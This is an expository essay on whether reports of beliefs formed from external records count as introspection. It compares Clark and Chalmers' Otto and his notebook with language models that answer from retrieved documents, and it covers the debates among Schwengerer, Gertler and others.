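# Introspective access to beliefs formed from external information, in humans and language models

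## The question and the terms it needs

Introspection is how people learn about their own current or very recent mental states, such as what they believe, want, feel or seem to see. The usual examples are itches, pains and passing thoughts, which are all internal, but many beliefs depend more on the outside world. People rely on notebooks, calendars and search results, and language models (programs that have learned from large amounts of text to continue any text they are given) often answer from documents that a search engine has just fetched. One can still ask these people and models what they believe, why they believe it and how sure they are. The questions are whether their replies count as introspection and whether those replies are accurate.

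*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes a fictional man, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease. He carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he finds in the notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off walking. This report adds that, after reading the entry, he says, "I believe it is on 53rd Street."

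A user asks a language model the same question. The software around the model runs a search and adds a page about the museum to the model's input, and the model answers "53rd Street". The user asks why it thinks so, and the model replies that it took the address from the page.

Otto and the model can each report what they believe, what the belief is based on and how confident they are, and they may get one of these right and the others wrong. Suppose Otto says that he believes the museum is on 53rd Street, that he remembers the address from a visit years ago, and that he is completely certain of it. He is right about what he believes, since he goes to 53rd Street. He is wrong about his source, because he read the address a minute ago and has no memory of any visit. He is also wrong about his confidence, because he rang the museum to check before leaving, which he would hardly have done if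 he were completely certain.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that turn out right. Otto could describe his own state accurately and still be badly calibrated, for example if he is as certain of his notebook entries as he claims but only six in ten are correct.

### When a notebook entry is a belief

Clark and Chalmers invented Otto to argue that some of his beliefs are partly in the notebook. They begin with a less contentious example, the computer game Tetris, in which players must judge whether a falling shape will fit a slot. According to measurements they cite, rotating the shape 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with a button, including the time to select the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination. Players therefore use the button to find out whether the shape fits as well as to put it in place. If a neural implant did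 the rotating, few people would hesitate to call the process thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently because it is outside the skull. Their general claim, now known as the parity principle, is that a part of the world is part of the cognitive process when it functions as a process that we would readily count as cognitive if it happened in the head.

Clark and Chalmers then extend their argument from processes to beliefs. Inga, whose memory is healthy, hears about the same exhibition as Otto and recalls the museum's address. Before she recalled it, she had a standing belief, which was stored and available for use. While she is thinking of the address, the belief is occurrent. Otto's notebook entry does for him what stored memory does for Inga, so on this view he too believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook. This is an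 extended belief, a standing belief stored partly outside the head. Clark and Chalmers add a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, and so walks to 51st Street. If beliefs explain where people walk, the twins have different beliefs because their notebooks differ.

An opponent can answer that until Otto looks, he believes only that the address is in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers think this adds "one step too many" to every explanation of what Otto does, as if we explained Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. The two sides disagree only about the time before Otto reads the entry, since both can accept that he believes what it says once he has read it.

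Not every scrap of paper qualifies. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of the case that make "belief" the natural word:

1. The notebook is a constant in Otto's life: where it would be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it.
2. The information in it is directly available, without difficulty.
3. On retrieving the information he endorses it automatically.
4. He consciously endorsed it at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

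Philosophers dispute the fourth feature, past conscious acceptance, and Clark and Chalmers call it "arguable". People may acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them, through subliminal perception or because someone has tampered with their memory. Requiring past acceptance also makes a person's history part of what it is to believe something. One could avoid that by dropping the fourth feature and reading the first as a claim about how Otto is now disposed to act. Clark and Chalmers hold that the other three features certainly play a crucial role, and that the word "belief" applies less clearly as fewer of them are present. A guidebook that Otto consulted once would hardly count, and they expect the Internet to lack several of the features for most people.

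By this standard, the page in front of the language model is more like the guidebook than the notebook. It is readily available during the session, but the model does not habitually consult it and never endorsed it beforehand. A file of notes that a model kept and consulted in every session would be more like the notebook.

### What a report must be to count as introspection

Even if the entry is part of Otto's belief, it is a further question whether he introspects when he reads it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), an entry by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, gives six conditions that philosophers have placed on the process:

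1. Mentality: it yields judgments about mental states, and not, at least directly, about anything outside the mind.
2. First person: it yields judgments about one's own mind only.
3. Temporal proximity: it concerns states that are going on now or have only just passed.
4. Directness: it does not go by way of evidence about the outside world, as when someone sees a car ahead and infers that she must be having a visual experience.
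5. Detection: it picks up a state that already exists and does not create the state it reports.
6. Effort: it takes a special act of reflection, which the mind does not perform all the time.

Few contemporary philosophers would call a process introspection if it did not meet some version of the mentality, first-person and temporal conditions. They disagree about the directness, detection and effort conditions, though on most accounts introspection meets at least two of them.

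"I believe that the museum is on 53rd Street" fits the list fairly well, since it describes a present state of mind. "I believe it because of this source" fits less well, because it is partly about a notebook or a web page, and about an event that may have happened weeks ago. Schwitzgebel's entry points out that you cannot know by introspection alone that you were thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk, although you may know that you now have a vivid memory of doing so. Likewise, a person may introspect that she seems to remember reading something in the newspaper. That she did read it there, and that she believes it because she read it, are further claims.

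"First-person" can mean that the states in question are one's own, or that only oneself can use the method of finding out about them. Reading a notebook can be first-person in the first sense but not the second. If the entry is part of Otto's belief, he learns something about his own mind by reading it, but his nurse can read it in the same way. Similarly, a woman who discovers from a mirror that she is angry learns about her own anger, but anyone else in the room can see her face. Schwitzgebel's first-person condition covers both meanings, since it limits introspection to one's own mind and also excludes any process that gives knowledge of other minds in a similar manner. Some philosophers would relax even the requirement that the mind be one's own.

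In *Introspection and Evidence*, the philosopher Alex Byrne uses the term "peculiar access" for a method of learning about mental states that works only in one's own case. I can find out that you have an itch by watching you scratch or by asking you, but I don't need to do either to find out that I have one. He says a person has "privileged access" if their beliefs about their own mental states are more likely to amount to knowledge than their beliefs about other people's. Because this is a comparison, a person can have privileged access without being very reliable. A novice astronomer may often be wrong about whether he is seeing a planet, but still judge this better than he judges whether a colleague is seeing one, since the colleague's telescope may be pointing somewhere else.

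Neither kind of access entails the other, as Byrne notes in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011). He gives the example of a clairvoyant who predicts winning horses from names that simply pop into his head. This method is special because it needs no evidence, but it might be wrong most of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes a suggestion by the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle that illustrates the converse: people know themselves somewhat better than they know others because they are always present to observe their own behaviour. That would make them more accurate without any special method. The same entry uses "privileged access" for both ideas together, a common habit that makes it easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for the other. Somebody deciding whether to trust a model's account of itself will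 care mostly about privileged access in the sense of greater accuracy, because the account adds little if an observer with the same transcript can do as well.

### How a language model stores and reads information

Shanahan (2024) explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that a language model, in the strict sense, is a function. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Software around the model builds an answer by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the sequence and running the function again.

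Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Parametric knowledge is knowledge that the model acquires in training and that its weights encode (Augenstein 2026, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*). The model can use this knowledge to answer questions without being given a document. Updating it by retraining is expensive, so it goes out of date. The context is the text that the model has before it in the current session, including its own earlier words. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) lists user instructions, retrieved documents and tool output as the usual outside contributions to the context.

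Retrieval-augmented generation adds a search step to make up for gaps and outdated facts in a model's weights. A retriever finds passages that seem relevant to the question, and the software places them in the context before the model answers. According to *Parameters vs. Context* (2026), when a passage and the weights disagree, the model may blindly follow a misleading passage or wrongly rely on its parametric knowledge.

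In *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, Farahani and Johansson (2024) give a small demonstration of how easily the balance can shift. They asked ATLAS, a retrieval model from 2023, for the capital of Sweden and varied the one sentence it had as context.

| Content of the sentence | Answer from ATLAS | Probability of that answer |
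|---|---|---|
| Milan became Sweden's capital in 1634 | Milan | 0.95 |
| Milan became Italy's capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.64 |
| Stockholm became Sweden's capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.84 |
| Milan has been well known in Sweden since 1634 | Milan | 0.98 |

The false sentence about Sweden evidently supplied the answer "Milan". With the sentence about Italy, "Stockholm" must have come from the weights, because the context did not contain it. With the true sentence, nobody can tell from the answer alone which source it came from, since both would give the same one. The sentence about Milan's fame gives no reason to think that Milan is the capital, yet it seems to have produced that answer, with the highest probability of the four. When Farahani and Johansson left out the mention of Sweden, ATLAS went back to "Stockholm".

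So a document can support an answer without having produced it, or the reverse. A stated reason or citation is faithful to the degree that it identifies what produced the answer, so a citation can fully support the answer and still be unfaithful.

Unlike Otto, who endorses his notebook automatically, models do not automatically endorse what the search step supplies. Augenstein reports that they often ignore the context when it conflicts with what they learned in training. Her group also found, unexpectedly, that altered documents swayed models more easily on facts that never change than on facts that change often, which most need updating. When models checked claims, conflict tended to push them towards the document. On common-sense questions, where conflicts were fewer, they relied more on their weights. Augenstein cautions that outright conflicts are rare in documents that real searches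 return, and that artificial test sets exaggerate their effect.

Besides the weights and the visible text, a model has a working record of the session. For each token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key *k* and a value *v*. When the model processes a later token, it forms a third list, a query *q*, compares it with the earlier keys and takes a weighted average of the corresponding values:

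output = Σ *wᵢvᵢ*, with *wᵢ* proportional to exp(*q·kᵢ*/√*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the lists, and the weights *wᵢ* add up to one. The better a key matches the query, the more its value contributes. Since the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them each time.

The cache holds more than a copy of the words. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) give a model the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" and ask for the capital of France. In another run, they ask the same question after a sentence about snow melting on the hills. The model answers "Paris" both times, in identical words, but the cached numbers for the question and answer can differ because the model computed them after reading different sentences. They then ask the model whether its answer came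 from the document or from its own knowledge, and call the reply a source report. A model giving a source report has, in principle, more information to draw on than a person reading the transcript. Anyone can read the transcript, as with Otto's notebook. An engineer with access to the machine can copy and alter the cache, but nobody can read it the way they read the transcript.

### What "belief" means here

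Some researchers object to saying that language models have beliefs. Shanahan accepts talk of the knowledge encoded in a bare model but finds it misleading to credit a "completely passive entity" with beliefs. He thinks the word is more appropriate for systems that contain a model and take actions. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) denies that such systems have human-like understanding or unified beliefs, and recommends keeping "belief" for carefully specified functional roles.

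A state's functional role is what causes it, what it combines with and what behaviour it leads to. Functionalists define mental states by these roles but disagree about how much the definition should specify. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) contrasts two versions of functionalism. Narrow dispositionalists require only certain patterns of behaviour and thinking, and on their view systems built on language models can have beliefs. Psychofunctionalists take the roles from an empirical theory of human cognition, and may deny that these systems have beliefs because they differ so much internally from humans.

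The weaker, dispositional version has the merit that one can test it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether a single number, standing for a model's degree of belief, predicts its answers to many different requests about the same case. They used three kinds of case: whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result. For each of 500 cases of each kind they made 16 requests. Some asked for a probability, others for a decision under stated costs or betting odds. If *z* is the degree of belief, the chance of a "yes" to request *j* follows

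logit Pr(yes) = *αⱼ* + *βⱼ* · logit(*z*)

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, and *α* and *β* describe how belief turns into choice for that request. Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation. Less capable models did much worse. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

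These were simple yes-or-no unknowns, and good prediction does not settle whether the models really believe anything. But in all three settings the model formed its view from material in the prompt (a patient's data, a game transcript, the description of an experiment), and this is the kind of belief at issue when a model answers from a retrieved page. In this functional sense, a model believes that *p* if its answers and choices are consistent with each other in the way they would be if it took *p* to be true. This definition does not depend on whether the model is conscious. David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs" similarly in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, leaving open whether they are beliefs in the full sense.

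We also need to say whose beliefs these are. Chalmers argues that the thing a user talks to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not as the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. Smolin and Wilder offer some support for treating conversations separately. They find that a model's inferred beliefs shift as it reasons through a case, so one running instance may hold a belief that the underlying model, when queried afresh, does not. A belief that a model takes from a retrieved page likely belongs only to the conversation with that page in its context, and the same model may not hold it in another conversation.

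## The view that reading one's own record counts as introspection

If some of Otto's beliefs are in his notebook, reading it seems the obvious way for him to find out what they are. Clark accepts this in *Memento's Revenge* (2010), where he counts Otto and the notebook as a single system. When Otto looks up the museum, information passes only from one part of the system to another, as it does when Inga recalls the address. For the system as a whole, Clark writes, the lookup is "more like an act of introspection than one of perception".

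Clark was answering the philosopher Keith Butler, who had objected that Otto has to look at his notebook while Inga "has to look at nothing". Clark admits that each side risks begging the question. Otto perceives something outside his mind only if the notebook is outside it, and they disagree about whether it is. So Clark's remark follows from the idea of extended belief but doesn't independently support it.

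Martin Davies, another philosopher, suggested two ways to tell perception from introspection without settling this first. First, Otto could misread his notebook. Clark replies that Inga can also go wrong while retrieving a sound memory, so a mistake at this stage need not be a mistake of perception. Second, anyone could read the notebook, but only Inga has access to her memory. Clark thinks human memory just happens to be private. If scientists found a way for you to tap into his stored memories, they would still be his. In reply to a different objection, he mentions people who recall a passage by picturing the page and inspecting the picture. They do something very like reading, and nobody doubts that they are using their own memory.

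These replies do more to show that the notebook could be Otto's memory than that reading it is introspection. If you tapped into Clark's memories, they would still be his, but you would not be introspecting. When Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, she is thinking about New York. She needs a further step to get to "I believe that the museum is on 53rd Street", and so does Otto.

### Writing down facts about one's own mind

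Carter and Pritchard (2018), in *Extended Self-Knowledge*, imagine a version of Otto, called Otto*, who records his own beliefs, feelings and desires in his notebook and looks them up when he has forgotten them. They use him to construct a challenge to self-knowledge, starting from three ways in which knowing one's own mind seems to differ from knowing other things. First, it is direct, but Otto* has to consult his notebook. Second, it carries authority, because other people normally take our word for what we believe, but if a lot depended on Otto* being right, we would probably want to check his notebook. Third, we get it by introspection, a method that nobody else can use on us, but Inga could read Otto*'s notebook as easily as he does.

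Carter and Pritchard allow that people do not know all their mental states in these special ways, since they may suppress some. But for self-knowledge to be an interesting kind of knowledge, every mental state must at least be one that somebody could know directly, authoritatively or by introspection. If the mind extends into the notebook, the entries there are among Otto*'s mental states, and once he has forgotten them nobody can know them in any of these ways. Self-knowledge would then be much less special than we thought. Carter and Pritchard reject this conclusion, holding that knowledge can depend heavily on things outside the body and still be self-knowledge, and that cases like this one illustrate how self-knowledge can be extended.

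A notebook can teach its owner about himself, but an entry about a feeling can go out of date. Suppose Otto* reads "I am fond of my neighbour", which he wrote before they quarrelled. If he trusts the entry, he will believe that he is fond of her, but this will not make him fond of her. In contrast, when he reads and trusts the entry about the museum, he does believe that the museum is on 53rd Street, whatever he believed before.

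### Neither introspection nor mind-reading

In *Extending Introspection*, Schwengerer returns to the notebook of plain facts. He assumes that its entries can be among Otto's beliefs, and asks what Otto is doing when he reads one and says what he believes. Otto seems simply to detect his belief, as people do in introspection. But he uses evidence that someone beside him could use just as well, which we don't expect of introspection.

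Schwengerer requires introspection to give both privileged and peculiar access. Otto is reliable about his extended beliefs, because the notebook would not hold his beliefs if he could not find and understand his entries. But a bystander who reads the same notebook is just as reliable. Otto has the evidence more often, since he carries the notebook all the time. Schwengerer calls this accidentally privileged access, because other people could in principle have the same evidence. Someone who followed Otto everywhere and read over his shoulder would miss none of his extended beliefs. Access is essentially privileged only if other people could not get that evidence, or anything sufficiently similar, even in principle. Schwengerer also argues that the bystander does not need to establish that the notebook meets the conditions for extended belief. The bystander needs to know only that it is Otto's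 notebook, and Otto needs to know that too.

Otto's access is not peculiar either, since he and the bystander both read the notebook. The philosopher Brie Gertler argues from this that the notebook is not part of Otto's mind. Schwengerer still holds that Otto's beliefs can extend into the notebook, and looks for another account of how Otto knows what he believes.

The obvious alternative to introspection is mind-reading, or attributing mental states on the evidence of behaviour and circumstances. People sometimes do this to themselves. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, Emma learns that her friend Harriet loves a man whom Emma has never thought of as a husband. Surprised by how strongly she reacts, Emma infers that she wants him to marry no one but her. Otto has no such reaction to interpret. He only says that he believes the museum is on 53rd Street, and his saying so is what we are trying to explain.

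Schwengerer considers other evidence that Otto might use. Otto might remember that he usually acts on what he reads in the notebook, although with Alzheimer's disease he may well not. Even if he did, this would not tell him what he believes about the museum. If he also used the entry itself as evidence, he would be using his belief to discover that same belief, whereas mind-reading requires the evidence and the state to be different things. Or he might infer from the entry that he once wrote it, and therefore that he believes it. But Clark and Chalmers doubt that past endorsement is necessary for belief, and if the entry is on a phone, there is no handwriting to check, so he may be unable to rule out that someone else typed it.

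Schwengerer sees four possible responses to the problem. One could loosen the definition of introspection so that it no longer requires special access, or loosen the definition of mind-reading so that the state itself can be part of the evidence. One could also give up extended belief, or accept that reading one's own record is a separate way of knowing one's mind and needs its own explanation. He finds independent arguments in the literature for all four, and chooses the last because it requires no changes to other people's theories. That is a rather weak reason to think it true, so his case depends largely on how well his explanation works.

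### The rule that Otto follows

Schwengerer borrows the idea of an epistemic rule, a rule for forming beliefs, from a 2005 article by Byrne. Byrne's example is Mrs Hudson, who hears the doorbell and concludes that somebody is at the door:

DOORBELL: If the doorbell rings, believe that there is someone at the door.

She follows this rule if she forms the belief because she recognises that the doorbell is ringing. Recognising is a kind of knowing, so if the noise came from the television, she has not followed the rule, even if she thought it was the doorbell. A rule is good if following it usually produces true beliefs, so "If you are hungry, believe that it is sunny outside" is a bad rule.

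Byrne proposes that we know our own beliefs by following this rule:

BEL: If *p*, believe that you believe that *p*.

Byrne calls BEL self-verifying because following it guarantees that the self-ascription is true. Nobody can follow the rule without recognising that *p*, and anyone who recognises that *p* believes that *p*. This makes it better than the rule about hunger, although it looks equally bad at first because we have never heard of most truths. It would be hopeless as a rule about other people, since the museum's being on 53rd Street is no reason to think that a stranger believes it is. *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* connects BEL with the philosopher Gareth Evans's remark that one answers the question whether one believes that *p* by considering whether *p* is true, which philosophers call the transparency method. The paper denies that this method explains privileged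 access.

Schwengerer's own rule for Otto is a close relative:

NOTEBOOK: If your notebook says that *p*, believe that you believe that *p*.

He concedes that Otto is in a sense following BEL, because Otto recognises that *p* by looking at the notebook. He prefers a separate rule partly because BEL works so badly for other people, and the notebook does not seem to give Otto such a large advantage over them. NOTEBOOK also works better when an entry is false. Otto cannot strictly follow BEL then, because nobody can recognise a falsehood as true, but he can still follow NOTEBOOK, which only requires him to recognise what is in the notebook.

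Schwengerer first argues that Otto can reliably tell when the rule applies:

1. Otto has a belief that extends to the contents of his notebook.
2. His belief can extend to them only if they are readily accessible to him.
3. So they are readily accessible to him.
4. If they are, he can reliably recognise that the notebook says that *p* whenever it does.
5. So he can reliably recognise this.

Only step 4 needs defending, and Schwengerer asks what else ready access could mean. Mrs Hudson has no such guarantee, because she might be wearing headphones. From here Otto needs only the ability to reason from the condition to the conclusion. The second argument is that he will then end up with a true belief:

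1. If Otto reads in his notebook that *p*, he automatically endorses *p*.
2. Anyone who endorses *p* believes that *p*.
3. Otto reads in his notebook that *p*.
4. So he endorses *p*.
5. So he believes that *p*.

If Otto now says "I believe that *p*", he is right. Schwengerer relies here on Clark's explanation of endorsement: Otto does not usually scrutinize what he reads in the notebook and trusts it about as much as a clear memory. Schwengerer takes this to mean that Otto regards *p* as true and uses it in his reasoning. Schwengerer points out that the situation is unusual because the notebook is Otto's evidence for his statement about what he believes and also makes that statement true. When I believe that the sun is shining, by contrast, my evidence is what I see, but the sun makes my belief true.

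Schwengerer concludes that following NOTEBOOK is infallible, but Clark's condition is too weak to support this. Clark requires only that Otto endorse his entries "more-or-less" automatically and not usually scrutinise them. If Otto has just walked along 53rd Street without finding any museum, he may read the entry and think that it can't be right. If he still followed the rule, he would attribute to himself a belief he was rejecting. A more cautious conclusion is that the rule succeeds as often as Otto endorses what he reads.

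For the same reason, the rule would work badly for a language model if we replaced "notebook" with "context". A model that had ignored a retrieved page and relied on its training would claim to believe what the page said, even though the page had no influence on its answers.

### What an observer can do with the same record

A bystander can follow a separate rule, which Schwengerer calls O-NOTEBOOK. He adds a starred version of each rule for occurrent belief. Assuming that Otto's beliefs extend to his notebook, Schwengerer rates the four rules as follows.

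| Rule | If … | … then believe that … | Are the beliefs true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEBOOK | your notebook says that *p* | you believe that *p* | Always |
| O-NOTEBOOK | Otto's notebook says that *p* | Otto believes that *p* | Yes |
| NOTEBOOK* | your notebook says that *p* | you occurrently believe that *p* | Mostly or always |
| O-NOTEBOOK* | Otto's notebook says that *p* | Otto occurrently believes that *p* | Often not |

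O-NOTEBOOK* fails because Otto may be thinking about lunch while the bystander reads the museum entry. When Otto himself reads the entry, he is thinking about the museum. Schwengerer says Otto also has the advantage of guaranteed access to the notebook, since otherwise his beliefs would not extend to it, while the bystander has no such guarantee. He calls the overall difference minor and places Otto's self-knowledge between ordinary introspection and mind-reading.

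Otto's assured access seems to give him only accidental privilege by Schwengerer's own standards. He gets the evidence more dependably, but his privilege is still accidental because other people can have the same kind of evidence. An argument that he has more than accidental privilege has to rest on occurrent belief.

Schwengerer tests this with Paul Smart's character Otto++, who keeps his information in a private online store instead of a notebook. When Otto++ says "MOMA" aloud, his phone queries the store, and directions to the museum appear in his augmented reality glasses. He follows a rule called CLOUD, which is NOTEBOOK with "cloud-based data store" in place of "notebook". Schwengerer then supposes that the FBI watches Otto++ constantly through the cameras in his glasses, listens through his phone and has excellent software for inferring mental states from behaviour. He accepts that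 the FBI might know more about Otto++'s beliefs than Otto++ does. He thinks this doesn't undermine Otto++'s privileged access, because privileged access depends on how likely one's judgments are to amount to knowledge, not on how many one has.

He allows that the FBI could at best equal Otto++ on the beliefs in the store, but he thinks it must do worse on occurrent beliefs. The directions could appear and Otto++ could move his eyes across them without taking anything in, so nobody can be certain from his behaviour that he is thinking of the address. Otto++ supposedly knows that he is. If he does, it is presumably because he is aware of his own thinking, since the FBI can search the store as well as he can. So the one thing he knows better than a perfect observer is something he could not have learned from the record alone.

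### A forged entry

Suppose Otto's nephew imitates his handwriting and adds an entry to his notebook saying that the train to Boston leaves at noon. Otto has never known when it leaves. When his nurse asks him when he thinks the train leaves, he checks the notebook, trusts it as usual and replies, "I believe it leaves at noon." By Schwengerer's second argument, Otto is right about what he believes even if there is no such train, because he now believes that it leaves at noon and will set off for the station accordingly.

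Whether Otto believed the entry before he read it depends on whether an extended belief requires past acceptance, the fourth of Clark and Chalmers' features. If it does, Otto had no belief about the train until he read the entry. If the other three features are enough, he acquired the belief in his sleep, when his nephew finished writing the entry. Otto's statement is true on either view, so we cannot use its truth to decide between them. But if the nurse read the entry before Otto woke up and concluded that he believed it, she would be right only if past acceptance is not required.

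Otto may also be wrong about why he believes it. If he adds that he copied the time from a timetable last week, his explanation is false, even though he has followed NOTEBOOK perfectly. He also can't use the rule to work out how confident he is, since it only establishes that he has a belief.

Psychologists have altered people's external records in experiments, so the case is not far-fetched. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argues from the risk of sabotage against the extended mind. As Clark reports the argument, notebooks are in a public space where others may try to deceive us, so we check what we perceive in ways we do not check signals inside the brain. Clark grants that we are open to manipulation, but answers that we do not treat everything we perceive so cautiously. This is true, but Otto has a problem whether or not he is cautious. If he checks for forgeries, he no longer endorses his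 entries automatically, and the notebook is less like a memory. If he doesn't, anyone who can write in the notebook can give him new beliefs, and he will sincerely report them as his own.

### Detecting a belief or forming one

If there are extended beliefs and Otto's notebook entry is genuine, reading it reveals a standing belief that he already had, and also makes him think of the museum's address and accept it now. Only his accepting it now guarantees that he speaks truly when he says he believes it. A woman who trusted her encyclopedia completely could read about a country she had never heard of and truly say, "I believe that its capital is on the coast." She would have learned this about herself as securely as Otto does, but nobody would say that she had found an old belief of hers in the encyclopedia.

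Gertler, in *Privacy and dispositional beliefs*, imagines Otto misreading the "3" of "53rd Street" in his notebook as an "8" and heading for 58th Street. If he then said he believed the museum was on 58th Street, he would be right about what he was thinking but wrong about what he had stored.

In Otto's defence, BEL also allows a person to form a belief in the course of finding out whether she holds it. Somebody who has never considered whether penguins have knees can think about it, decide that they must, and truly report that she believes they do. If she is introspecting, it can hardly count against Otto that he forms his belief as he reads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Self-Knowledge* compares this to opening a refrigerator door, which lets you know that the light inside is on even if opening the door turned it on. Statements about oneself might be secure in the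 same way. But then access is not what makes them special, because having access to a fact means having a way to grasp something that was already so.

### Finding out by writing

Some philosophers welcome the idea that introspection partly creates the mental states it reveals. In *Radically Embodied Introspection*, Facchin and Rucinska (2025) argue that people often introspect by doing things in the world, such as keeping a diary. They assume a "radically embodied" theory of the mind, on which thinking consists in a person's interactions with her surroundings and does not require representations in her head. Their main example is Eve, who comes home after successfully defending her doctoral thesis. Her mother's only comment that day was that Eve's dress made her look fat. Eve writes in her diary that she hates her mother, had hoped to hear that her mother was proud, and feels stupid for having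 expected it.

Eve is upset when she starts writing. By trying the word "hate" and seeing whether it fits, she comes to understand her feeling as hatred, or perhaps realises that she has gone too far. Facchin and Rucinska find it unlikely that she works out how she feels before writing it down, because people cannot hold so much finished text in mind and usually discover what they want to say by writing it.

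They use Schwitzgebel's six conditions to decide whether this is introspection. They require a process to meet the mentality, first-person and temporal conditions, plus any two of directness, detection and effort. They think Eve's writing is direct because she does not have to learn some other fact first and infer her feeling from it, and it plainly takes effort. It fails the detection condition because her distress existed before she wrote but became hatred partly through the writing.

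Facchin and Rucinska answer several objections:

- **Eve is letting off steam, not trying to learn about herself.** She can do both, just as a child who shouts "I want teddy now!" expresses a desire and also reports it.
- **Strong emotion will distort what she writes.** It may, but people also deceive themselves when they introspect silently.
- **She is making up the feeling.** They compare her with Katrina, a nervous flyer who pretends to love flying in the hope that she eventually will. Katrina has to disregard how she feels now. Eve cannot, and being agitated and miserable, she could not sincerely describe her state as joy.
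- **The diary comes between Eve and her feeling.** A pen adds a causal step, but so do sunglasses, and we do not say that someone wearing them sees less directly. A practised writer does not have to think about the pen.
- **Diaries are a special case.** People do much the same when they talk to themselves, answer a therapist's questions or, like one grieving woman they describe, paint a map of their feelings.

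The second reply shows how limited Facchin and Rucinska's claim is. They use "knowledge" to include mere belief and say they are not investigating what gives people authority about themselves, so Eve might introspect in their sense and be mistaken. They also focus on knowledge that matters to a person's life and set aside trivial cases, such as knowing whether one believes that Paris is the capital of France.

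They also say explicitly that Eve learns about herself by writing, not by reading what she has written, which would arguably involve perceiving and interpreting the page. If she opened the diary a year later, she would be in Otto*'s position, reading about feelings she may no longer have.

We can still apply their way of counting conditions to the original Otto. His report concerns a current belief of his own, and looking up the entry takes some effort. The report is probably not direct, since he has to see the page first. Whether he is introspecting then depends on whether he detects a belief he already had. If he wrote the entry himself and already believed it, he does, and he meets enough of the conditions to be introspecting. If his nephew wrote the entry and beliefs require past acceptance, Otto had no belief to detect, so he is not introspecting, although his report is just as true.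 Otto cannot tell these cases apart by reading the notebook.

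## The view that introspection requires access others lack

Because anyone can read Otto's notebook, Schwengerer concludes that Otto does not know his extended beliefs by introspection, but he never doubts that Otto has them. Gertler (2007) does doubt this in *Overextending the mind?*. She accepts the first-person condition on introspection, which reading a notebook does not meet, and takes this as one of several signs that Clark and Chalmers are wrong to count the notebook as part of Otto's mind. But she agrees with them that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so she concludes that Inga's stored memories are not part of Inga's mind either.

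### The premise Gertler rejects

Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, a draft of the same chapter, breaks Clark and Chalmers' argument into seven steps:

1. The records in Otto's notebook play the same role in explaining his behaviour and his occurrent states as standing beliefs in his brain.
2. Standing beliefs in Otto's brain are mental states of his.
3. Anything that plays the same explanatory role as a person's mental state is itself a mental state of that person.
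4. So the records in the notebook are mental states of Otto's.
5. Anything that contains some of a person's mental states is part of that person's mind.
6. So the notebook is part of Otto's mind.
7. So the mind extends into the world.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of its premises. Gertler rejects the claim that standing beliefs are mental states, although the claim that notebook and brain play the same role looks the most vulnerable. On her view, only occurrent states, such as the thoughts, desires and sensations a person is having now, are mental without qualification. A stored belief is mental "only derivatively", because it can become occurrent or influence states that do. Otto's notebook therefore has the same status as his stored beliefs, and strictly speaking neither is part of his mind.

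Gertler thinks the dispute is about more than the word "mind", because Clark and Chalmers also draw a conclusion about the self. They say that Otto himself is best regarded as an organism and its notebook together. Gertler uses "self" to mean whatever is crucial in explaining what a person does, distinguishes her from other people, and consists of states to which she has unique access. This description already includes unique access, so her opponents can reply that they mean something else by the word. Gertler does not claim to have refuted them conclusively, and describes her aim as finding the best alternative for people who remain sceptical about extended minds.

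### Whether the notebook explains anything

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge had argued that what people are thinking depends partly on their surroundings, for instance on whether the liquid in their rivers really is water. Critics objected that changing the liquid, without changing anything inside the person, would not change how she behaves. Clark and Chalmers claim that their own theory has an advantage here, because a change in Otto's notebook may completely change what he does.

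Gertler replies that the notebook affects what Otto does only by changing what he thinks when he reads it. If Twin Otto, whose notebook says "51st Street", misreads it as "53rd", he will walk to 53rd Street like Otto. Taking away the notebook would affect Otto's walk, but so would taking away the pavement, and nobody counts the pavement among his beliefs. Clark and Chalmers object that explaining the walk by a standing belief about the notebook adds an unnecessary step, but this objection doesn't apply to Gertler, because she explains the walk without any standing beliefs.

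But Gertler's test seems too strict. Otto's thought of 53rd Street moves his legs only through nerve signals. If we keep those signals the same, the thought makes no difference to his walk either, yet she wants to say that it explains the walk.

Her argument also requires that stored beliefs affect behaviour only through occurrent ones. *Access Internalism and the Extended Mind* describes its author, the philosopher Declan Smithies, opening the fridge while making his morning coffee, too preoccupied with his plans for the day to think consciously about what he is doing. It is natural to say that he opens it because he wants milk and believes there is some in the fridge. If so, that belief has guided him without coming to mind.

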